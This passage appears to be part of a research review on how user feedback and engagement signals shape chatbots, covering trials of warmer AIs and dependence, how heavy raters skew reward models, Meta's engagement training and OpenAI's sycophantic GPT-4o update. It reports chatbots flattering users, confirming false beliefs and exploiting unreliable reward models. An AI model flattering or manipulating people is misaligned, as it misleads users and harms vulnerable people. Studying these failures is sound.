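Comparisons between the versions are more informative, because everyone faced the same final week. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will show rising wanting and falling liking. This implies a rate of about 25% with the warmer versions and 21% with the colder ones, so most people who showed this pattern with a warmer version would have shown it with a colder one too. The p-value was 0.025, but the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.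 Among people who had both a warmer AI and emotional topics, one more in every 11 showed the pattern than among people who had neither, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002.

The comparison with the single-session trial has two other weaknesses. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. They also asked the single-session group about future companionship a month after their only conversation, but asked the month-long group immediately after their last one. The warmer AI had no clear effect on the single-session group's answers, which could mean that one session is too few to create a lasting interest, or that any interest fades after a month without the AI.

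### Heavier use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Kirk and colleagues gave everyone roughly the same amount of exposure, but participants in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab could use the chatbot for longer than the researchers asked. For this trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

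The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. People who spent more time with it each day reported more emotional dependence and more compulsive use at the end, after adjusting for their scores at the start. They were also lonelier and spent less time with other people.

This association doesn't show that longer use caused dependence, because people chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming more dependent for other reasons may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average drop in loneliness could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues point out.

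In the trial, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users, but they reported less dependence than text users who spent the same amount of time. Developers therefore can't assume that the version people use longest makes them most dependent. The comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot, and the voice's advantage over text disappeared among heavy users.

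The trial didn't track enjoyment from session to session, so it can't show whether liking and wanting diverged. Most participants also reported little dependence. The average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the researchers first measured it, after a week of use.

Typical users may be the wrong people to study. In the companion report *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest signs. A trial of the general public will include few such users, and their experience could differ greatly from the average.

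### Dependence a year later

A month may be too short for dependence to develop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which 89 people used an assigned AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. They used it for purposes such as managing stress or talking through personal struggles, while another 60 people carried on as normal. The assigned users reported more attachment and satisfaction afterwards, but neither group showed a measurable rise in dependence.

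In August 2025, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey. Nobody had assigned them any AI use in the meantime.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |

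Dependence on AI rose during the follow-up year, while positive and negative attitudes both weakened. This resembles wanting that grows as liking falls, but the measures don't match those concepts well. The attitude questions were about AI in general, so news and public debate could have affected the answers as much as people's own use did. Motivation to use AI also fell that year, whereas increased wanting would predict a rise. A simpler explanation is that using AI became routine, so people relied on it more but felt less strongly about it.

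The rise was also small. The lowest possible dependence score is 5, and only 39% of people had a higher score in August 2025 than a year earlier. At the follow-up, people originally assigned to five weeks of emotional AI use didn't differ significantly from the others. Everyone had access to AI during the year and the products changed, so Suh and colleagues can't separate the effect of exposure from other changes. People who didn't return were younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who returned), so the survey may have missed some of the people at greatest risk.

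The follow-up also measured problematic use, such as losing sleep over AI or hiding how much one uses it. People who used AI more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was stronger, at 0.69, for people who used it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. Both correlations come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the use or the problems came first. But they suggest a developer who treats every heavy user as dependent will misclassify many people, such as a programmer who uses an assistant all day and forgets about it in the evening.

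Dependence is hard to measure, even with a questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing dependence scales didn't match participants' own reports of whether they were dependent. The groups it compared differed in how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed, but not in how long ago they had started or how long their sessions lasted.

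### When people choose their own exposure

Studies of people who choose to use AI companions often describe relationships that deepen over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues in which people came to trust a chatbot more and became more willing to confide in it. It also cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which more frequent users were more attached. In the survey, more attached users tended to have greater well-being but a less clear sense of self.

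These results seem to contradict the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found, but the studies involved different kinds of people. People who already have an AI companion have found something they value in it, and most of those who found nothing have stopped using one. Only a third of the UK participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and many would probably never have chosen a relationship-seeking AI.

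Companion users also bring habits from one system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This convergence in perception doesn't show that they enjoyed the chatbot more. But it suggests that a person who is new to one chatbot and has a companion elsewhere may count as a first-time user only briefly.

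Results are also harder to interpret when people choose their own exposure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, everyone had the same schedule, so differences in enjoyment couldn't determine who had more sessions. When people choose, those who want more conversations have more, so frequent users will be more attached even if frequent use has no effect on attachment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed 439 users, found that people who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using a chatbot later, with an odds ratio of 1.95. How much they confided in the chatbot made no significant difference. Intensive early use may have created a habit, or the intensive users may simply have been the people who liked the chatbot most.

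Even a rise within the same group of people can have several causes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. This measure exaggerates the change, because a single companionable exchange counts and people who talk more have more chances to have one. As a share of each person's exchanges, companionship rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

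That growth followed the release of GPT-4o, which made spoken conversation with ChatGPT more natural. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as expressions of feeling, went from about 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. Much of the growth may therefore have come from changes in the product rather than from attachment increasing with repeated exposure.

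Choosing when to use a chatbot also affects how quickly people habituate to it. Enjoyment has time to recover when people can stop when bored and come back a week later, which a fixed weekday schedule doesn't allow. The decline that Kirk and colleagues measured could therefore be steeper than the decline among occasional users, while people who use a chatbot many times a day might tire of it faster than the study's participants did. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a warmer or colder AI and letting them decide when to return, without paying them for each session.

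## How frequent raters gain weight in a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on one pool of feedback in which every comparison counts equally, so someone who submits 30 comparisons has 30 times as much influence as someone who submits one. If frequent raters have different preferences from other users, the reward model can learn to favour answers that most users like less, even when nobody has left, changed their mind or changed how they use a rating scale.

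### One vote per comparison

Suppose 1,000 chatbot users choose between warmer and more neutral answers. The 900 light users submit one comparison each, and the 100 heavy users submit 30 each.

| | People | Comparisons | Share choosing the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 900 | 900 | 40% |
| Heavy users | 100 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Everyone, counting each comparison once | 1,000 | 3,900 | 63.1% |
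| Everyone, counting each person once | 1,000 | – | 43% |

Heavy users are 10% of the people but supply 77% of the comparisons. The warmer answer wins in the pooled data, although the average person is more likely to choose the neutral one.

The reward model turns these shares into scores. Let p be the share choosing the warmer answer and d the warmer answer's score minus the neutral answer's. The average Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

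−p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, which means d = ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives d = +0.54 for the pooled share of 63.1% and −0.28 for a share of 43%. The formula has no term for who made a comparison, so the 30 comparisons from one person count as much as 30 from different people.

The gap between the two ways of counting has a simple general form:

pooled share = average person's share + Cov(n, p_i) / average n

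Here n is the number of comparisons a person submits and p_i is that person's chance of choosing the warmer answer. In the example, the covariance is 0.783 and the average n is 3.9, so pooling adds 20.1 percentage points to the warmer answer's share. Even if the heavy users submitted only five comparisons each, the warmer answer would still have a majority of the pooled comparisons, at 50.7%.

Collecting more feedback of the same kind would not help. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the average of many labels is an unbiased estimate of a population's preference if the developer draws each annotator independently from that population. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers of reward models widely rely on a similar assumption, often without realising it. In the example, heavy users supply 77% of the comparisons, so collecting ten times as much data would only give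 a more precise estimate of the 63.1%.

Pooling can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. If all 3,900 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points. But if each person always makes the same choice, a heavy user's 30 comparisons provide no more information about the population than one would, and the standard error is about 3.5 points.

Training the chatbot on these scores can enlarge the effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The setting β controls how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 5, it would end up giving the warmer answer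 94% of the time with the pooled scores, but 20% with scores that count each person once.

### Informative cluster size

Biostatisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as one patient's teeth or one user's comparisons. Its size is informative when it is related to the outcome.

Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) describe an example from dental studies in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*. Patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. A researcher who counts every tooth equally gives more weight to patients with more teeth, and so overestimates the dental health of the typical patient.

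*Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (2014), by the same three statisticians, gives an example from toxicology. Pregnant animals that are especially sensitive to a poison may lose more fetuses and also have more offspring with birth defects. Small litters then have a higher proportion of defects, so counting every pup equally understates the risk to a typical litter.

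Cluster size is not informative if

E(Y | X, N) = E(Y | X)

where Y is the outcome for a randomly chosen member of a cluster, X is what the researcher knows about that member, and N is the size of the cluster. In other words, once the researcher knows X, the size of the cluster doesn't help to predict the outcome. In the chatbot example it clearly does, because people with N = 1 choose the warmer answer 40% of the time and people with N = 30 choose it 70% of the time.

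*Within-cluster resampling* (Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg, 2001) proposes drawing one observation at random from each cluster, analysing that smaller dataset, repeating this many times and averaging the results. With each user as a cluster, every draw from the chatbot data would contain 900 choices by light users and 100 by heavy users, and the warmer answer would win 43% of the choices on average.

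In 2003 Williamson, Datta and Satten got essentially the same result in large samples with much less computation. They gave each observation a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of observations in its group. If each user is a group, a heavy user's 30 comparisons have a weight of 1/30 each and together count as much as a light user's single comparison.

The right way to count depends on the developer's aim. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish a treatment's average effect across participants from its average effect across clusters, such as hospitals. The two can differ, and a method that estimates one may be biased for the other. Similarly, a chatbot developer could aim to satisfy as many people as possible or to satisfy people in as many conversations as possible. The second aim would justify giving heavy users more weight.

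Pooled feedback doesn't reliably serve the second aim either, because it weights people by how much they rate, not by how much they use the system. If two people each have 30 conversations and one rates all of them while the other rates one, the first has 30 times the influence. People who never rate, like most of the software developers in *Reading Between the Lines*, have no influence under either method.

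### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a reward model handles differences between raters that it can't observe. The paper calls anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". A rater's identity and how often they rate are both examples.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

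Suppose leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to each of the 80% of students with high incomes, and including it is worth 20 points to each of the other 20%. Including it then has an average net benefit of 3.2 points, but it still loses the comparison by 80% to 20%, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling could make this worse in practice, since a heavy user's mild preference may count 30 times and a light user's urgent need only once.

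Their main theorem identifies the rule by which a reward model combines conflicting preferences. It is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the scores minimise the loss, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance:

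average over b of σ(r_a − r_b) = Borda(a)

The left side rises as r_a rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The later work adds that the ranking holds even when the choices don't follow the formula, as when raters have conflicting tastes.

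With two answers, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first, but with three or more it can rank an answer first even though a majority prefers another. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three people prefer blue to red and red to green. If everyone compares every pair once, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model would rank red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

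The number of comparisons each person submits can change this result. If the three people who like blue best submit every comparison twice, blue wins 12 comparisons, red 10 and green 2. The reward model then ranks blue first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The Borda result therefore still applies to feedback from users, but its probabilities describe a randomly chosen comparison rather than a randomly chosen person. The Borda count is attractive partly because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. But in pooled feedback, an answer that heavy users like and most other people dislike can look broadly acceptable.

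Developers can choose a different voting rule. Many take the majority verdict on each pair before training, and according to Halpern and colleagues this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the original colour example, blue would come first because it beats both red and green by three to two. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

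But changing the voting rule doesn't change whose preferences are counted. The Borda and Copeland rules both pick the warmer answer in the pooled chatbot data because, with only two answers, both rules choose the one that wins most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, but a user who wants to influence a chatbot can do so more easily by rating more often.

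Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input. They summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. They tested the model on comparisons collected by Anthropic from raters who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. One version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower figure reflected the conflict between the two sets of instructions, even though the model had no labels showing which instructions each comparison followed.

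The range can also make a reward model more cautious. In a test with prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. Another version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so in 13%.

The researchers didn't test whether the method can detect a disagreement between frequent and occasional raters. Even if it can, the predicted range would still reflect the pool, and heavy users would supply 77% of the evidence for that range in the chatbot example.

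### How concentrated feedback is

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 paid crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's comparison data, and that every comparison had equal weight in training. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that the whole pool was about 115 people and that the public dataset doesn't record who made which comparison. Outside researchers therefore can't give each person equal weight or check whether the busiest 20 had unusual preferences.

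Paid feedback can avoid such concentration. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, nearly ten times as many.

Developers have less control when people volunteer. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations and ratings in 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few of them supplied a significant proportion of the data, and that the dataset probably over-represents those people's values and interests. The project encouraged heavy contribution by awarding points and publishing daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards.

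Ratings are similarly concentrated on Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate notes that others attach to posts. About 20% of raters give roughly 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

On Arena, a public site for comparing models, most people vote only a few times. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three each. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found an average of 3.7 votes per voter in 1.8 million votes cast up to August 2024. But among votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, the most active 1% of voters cast 22%. The true concentration could be higher or lower because the data identify voters by network address, so an office may count as one voter and one person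 as several.

Chen and colleagues also provide rare evidence that the number of votes a person has cast is related to how they vote. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to say that both answers were bad, which made up about 17% of votes. This doesn't show that frequent voters prefer different answers, since rejecting both expresses no preference between them.

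Averages can hide how much the most active users contribute. On 3D Arena, where people compare AI-generated 3D objects, 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 and a mean of 15.2 per user. The 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes each, about 300 people, must have cast at least 12% of all votes, and the published figures are compatible with a much larger share. *3D Arena* (2025) nonetheless concludes that participation is broad and that no small group of "super voters" dominates.

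Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar skew in the WildChat logs. These figures show that a minority of people often supplies much of the feedback. How far that shifts a reward model depends on whether the minority's preferences differ from other people's, which these figures don't measure.

### When unequal weight is harmless

If heavy and light users choose the warmer answer equally often, the covariance between activity and preference is zero, so pooling their votes doesn't change the result, even when a few users cast most of them. Chen and colleagues found that the share of Arena votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models. When they excluded the most active 1% of voters, who cast 22% of the votes, the share still rose by 1.65 points a month.

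Heavy and light users can also prefer the same answer by different margins. If 60% of light users' choices had gone to the warmer answer, its share would be 67.7% in the pooled data and 61% counting each person once. The reward model would rank it first either way. But the difference between the two answers' scores would be 0.74 with the pooled data instead of 0.45, so warmth would count for too much when the score is combined with other rewards.

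Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another harmless case, in which hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The reward model then still ranks answers by their average value to the people in the data. A preference for warmth among heavy users breaks this condition because it favours one kind of answer.

Unequal weight also does less damage when the reward model can tell the two groups' situations apart. Seaman and colleagues note in their review that cluster size stops being informative once a researcher includes it among the known facts, X. A reward model doesn't normally receive a user's activity level, but the request may hint at it, since heavy Copilot users did more programming than other users.

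In the chatbot example, assume that light users ask only everyday questions, while each heavy user makes 27 comparisons about programming and three about everyday questions. Light users now contribute 900 everyday comparisons and heavy users 300. Users chose the warmer answer in 47.5% of these, so its score is 0.10 below the neutral answer's. The model ranks the two answers correctly for everyday questions but still underestimates how much people prefer the neutral one.

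For programming questions, the model learns only from heavy users and scores the warmer answer 0.85 higher. This becomes a problem only when a light user first asks one and gets an answer suited to heavy users' tastes. If both groups ask a question in the same words, such as how to get over a breakup, the model can't tell them apart.

Giving frequent raters more weight could be an advantage if they take more care. *Users as Annotators* (2025) predicts that attentive users will favour the stronger of two models more often, while casual users might choose at random. If the 900 light users had clicked at random, half their choices would have gone to the warmer answer. Counting each person once would give that answer 52% and nearly erase the heavy users' real preference, while pooling the data would give it 65.4%. Random clicking is very unlikely to explain the 40% in the original example, because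 900 random clicks would almost never stray that far from half.

How often people give feedback is at best a rough guide to how careful they are. A more direct test is whether they give the same answer when asked the same thing again, but selecting raters this way can shift the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned in a particular direction, so a developer who discards apparently careless raters may change which view prevails as well as reduce the noise.

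## Whether training on user feedback favours dependence

Frequent raters can pull a reward model towards their own preferences. Some may use a chatbot heavily because they depend on it, meaning they find it hard to give up and get little benefit from it. Training on their feedback might produce a chatbot that makes more people dependent. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes attachment as a predictable consequence of optimising a system for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement.

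This worry combines three claims about different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How it could reward dependence |
|---|---|
| Heavy users' ratings | Dependent people rate often and prefer answers that keep them dependent |
| Usage signals | People return to a chatbot they can't give up as well as to one that helps them |
| One-off ratings | An answer makes a good first impression, and the developer never learns how it wears over time |

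The claims can call for opposite remedies. A developer who blames heavy users' ratings would give them less weight, while one who blames first impressions would want more ratings from repeat users, who have had time to tire of what first appealed to them.

### Ratings from heavy users

A minority of dependent users could in principle supply most of the feedback, just as a tenth of the users supplied 77% of the comparisons in the earlier example of warmer and more neutral answers. For training to favour dependence, those users would also have to prefer answers that foster it, and the reward model would have to learn that preference.

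Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on such preferences in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a person comes to believe something false, hands moral judgements over to the AI or lets it make personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that they were under surveillance. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word.

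Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Across subjects, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. The proportion fell well below average when a person showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. It stayed above average when a person had adopted a false belief. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, and someone who has just adopted a false belief usually hasn't noticed any harm.

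Higher approval doesn't prove that people preferred the risky answers. Many of the worrying conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who disliked the early answers would probably have stopped, so those who continued may have been mostly satisfied people. Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious Claude.

The study also can't show whether the approval came from heavy users, because the researchers didn't follow people from one conversation to the next. Disempowerment differs from dependence, since a person can adopt a false belief in one conversation and never come back. The researchers found disempowerment potential more often in conversations where people showed signs of struggling to function without Claude, but their main comparison of ratings doesn't cover reliance.

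Heavy users may not be the group whose feedback favours dependence. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy Copilot users did more programming than other users. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. If people who code with Claude all day supply most of the ratings, their feedback may have little effect on how Claude talks to someone who is lonely. The claim that heavy users' feedback favours dependence is more plausible for a companion chatbot, whose heavy users come mainly for personal conversation.

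The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's standard reward models favours disempowering answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. From N of these answers, they kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

If 20% of the answers were disempowering, a reward model that always scored them above the others would pick one from a random ten 89% of the time, failing only when none of the ten was disempowering. A reward model that always scored them below the others would almost never pick one. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would pick one about 20% of the time, however many answers it chose from.

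Anthropic's reward model behaved much like the indifferent one, as choosing from more answers did not change the rate much. However, Anthropic trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could behave differently.

Researchers could test the question more directly by training one reward model on first-time users' feedback and another on repeat users', then comparing their scores for the same answers. None of these studies did that, so the claim about heavy users' ratings depends on the untested assumption that dependent people prefer different answers from everyone else.

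### Return visits as a measure of success

A return visit looks the same in the logs whether a person comes back because the chatbot helps them or because they find it hard to stop using it. Suppose a developer gives each of two versions to 100 people. Forty people return to version A because it helps them. Thirty return to version B because it helps them, and another 15 because they find it hard to stop. Version B has a higher return rate (45% against 40%), although it helps fewer people. A developer who used return visits as a training reward, or to choose between finished models, would favour B.

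The New York Times reported that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that the company inadvertently destabilised some users' minds by adjusting the product.

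These cases show serious harm, but they can't show how much of it came from companies pursuing return visits. A company can track return rates without training on them, but it can still use a return-rate target to choose which model to release.

People's circumstances also contribute to dependence. *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that reliance often grew well before any acute crisis, as people turned to a chatbot to ease everyday discomfort or to get support when professional care was unavailable. The paper attributes the consequences to unmet needs combined with design that encourages engagement. Some of these people might have come to rely on a chatbot even if it had not been optimised for engagement.

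### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained on heart reactions, a form of explicit feedback they chose partly for its link to continued use. People using the Meta AI chatbot could add a heart to a response, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later.

After adjusting for factors such as how many prompts a person sent on the first day, they found that each 10-percentage-point rise in a person's ratio of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If 30% of people would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. The association may not be causal, since people who arrive enthusiastic may both give hearts and come back.

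The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million responses. They raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model would have enough examples. They used it to train three versions of a chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Users were randomly assigned to one of the three versions.

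| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent, although one person could have sent many. The 9.7% rise was only just significant on that assumption (p = 0.034), so it might not remain significant if the calculation allowed for repeat raters. The 28% rise is much more likely to.

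The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, people often gave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

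This result complicates the claim about usage signals. The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted return visits, but training on them taught the chatbot to say goodbye. Training a model on a signal that correlates with users' return visits doesn't necessarily teach it to cause them.

The result doesn't rule out dependence either. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence seems most likely. The test counted hearts but not return visits, so it can't show whether people came back more often.

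### Engagement in Meta's social chatbots

Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, pursued engagement more directly. They developed chatbots that play characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and tested each new model against the current one for seven days. They judged each model by breadth, the average share of periods (presumably days) in which a person used the chatbots, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used them.

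Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. For someone who would have used the chatbots on two days out of seven, an 8.8% rise in breadth would mean using them on about 2.2 days.

Depth can rise even if nobody uses the chatbots more, because it leaves out people who don't use them. If five people spend 10 minutes each and five spend 50, depth is 30 minutes. If the five lighter users stop, depth rises to 50. Breadth would fall, so reporting both measures helps reveal this selection effect.

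However, neither measure separates use that people value from use they regret. A week is also too short to show whether the extra use fades, lasts or becomes hard to give up. The tests show that a developer can increase engagement by training for it, but not whether this makes people more dependent.

Heavy users influence these models mainly through their conversations. Meta selects conversations from live traffic, and trained annotators judge which of two replies is more engaging. Those judgements provide the main reward. An annotator hasn't read months of similar replies, so they may enjoy a joke that the original user has seen many times. Meta reduces this problem by asking annotators to flag phrases that recur across conversations.

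Nie and colleagues select conversations so that at least 10% of the sample consists of first turns. They also balance short and long conversations, to improve both new users' experience and the retention of "power users". Conversations with any one character make up at most 3% of the sample. They don't mention a limit per user, so a very active person who talks to several characters might supply many conversations. Removing near-duplicate prompts would limit this only if the person kept saying similar things.

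Their twelfth version, V12, failed in the live test, where breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user traffic scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. V12 also used many more emojis than most other versions. The researchers concluded that they had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now try to keep the win rate on the user-traffic reward model below 65%.

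They also considered training directly on predictions of whether a person would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided against it because a model could exploit such predictions too easily. For example, people often save their thumbs-up for a friendly goodbye, so a reward model can learn to favour flattery. The reward models also scored replies too highly when the person had been in a good mood earlier in the conversation, whatever the quality of the latest reply.

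Nie and colleagues now use these predictions only as extra scores when choosing which generated replies to include in a training set. The scores still influence the chatbot, but less than if it were trained to maximise them.

Developers have clear reason to worry about usage signals, which can reward dependence as much as benefit. But neither Meta study measured dependence, and the voice results from Fang and colleagues suggest that heavier use is a poor measure of it.

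### First impressions and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of training on feedback going wrong in a widely used chatbot. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous model.

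In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account on May 2 described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

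A small change in weights can be enough to tip a model towards flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

At a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.1 higher than the flattering one, and at 0.4 the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights in either account.

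OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so most people in the live test had probably used it before. But the update's style of flattery was new to all of them, so a short test could overstate its appeal even to experienced users.

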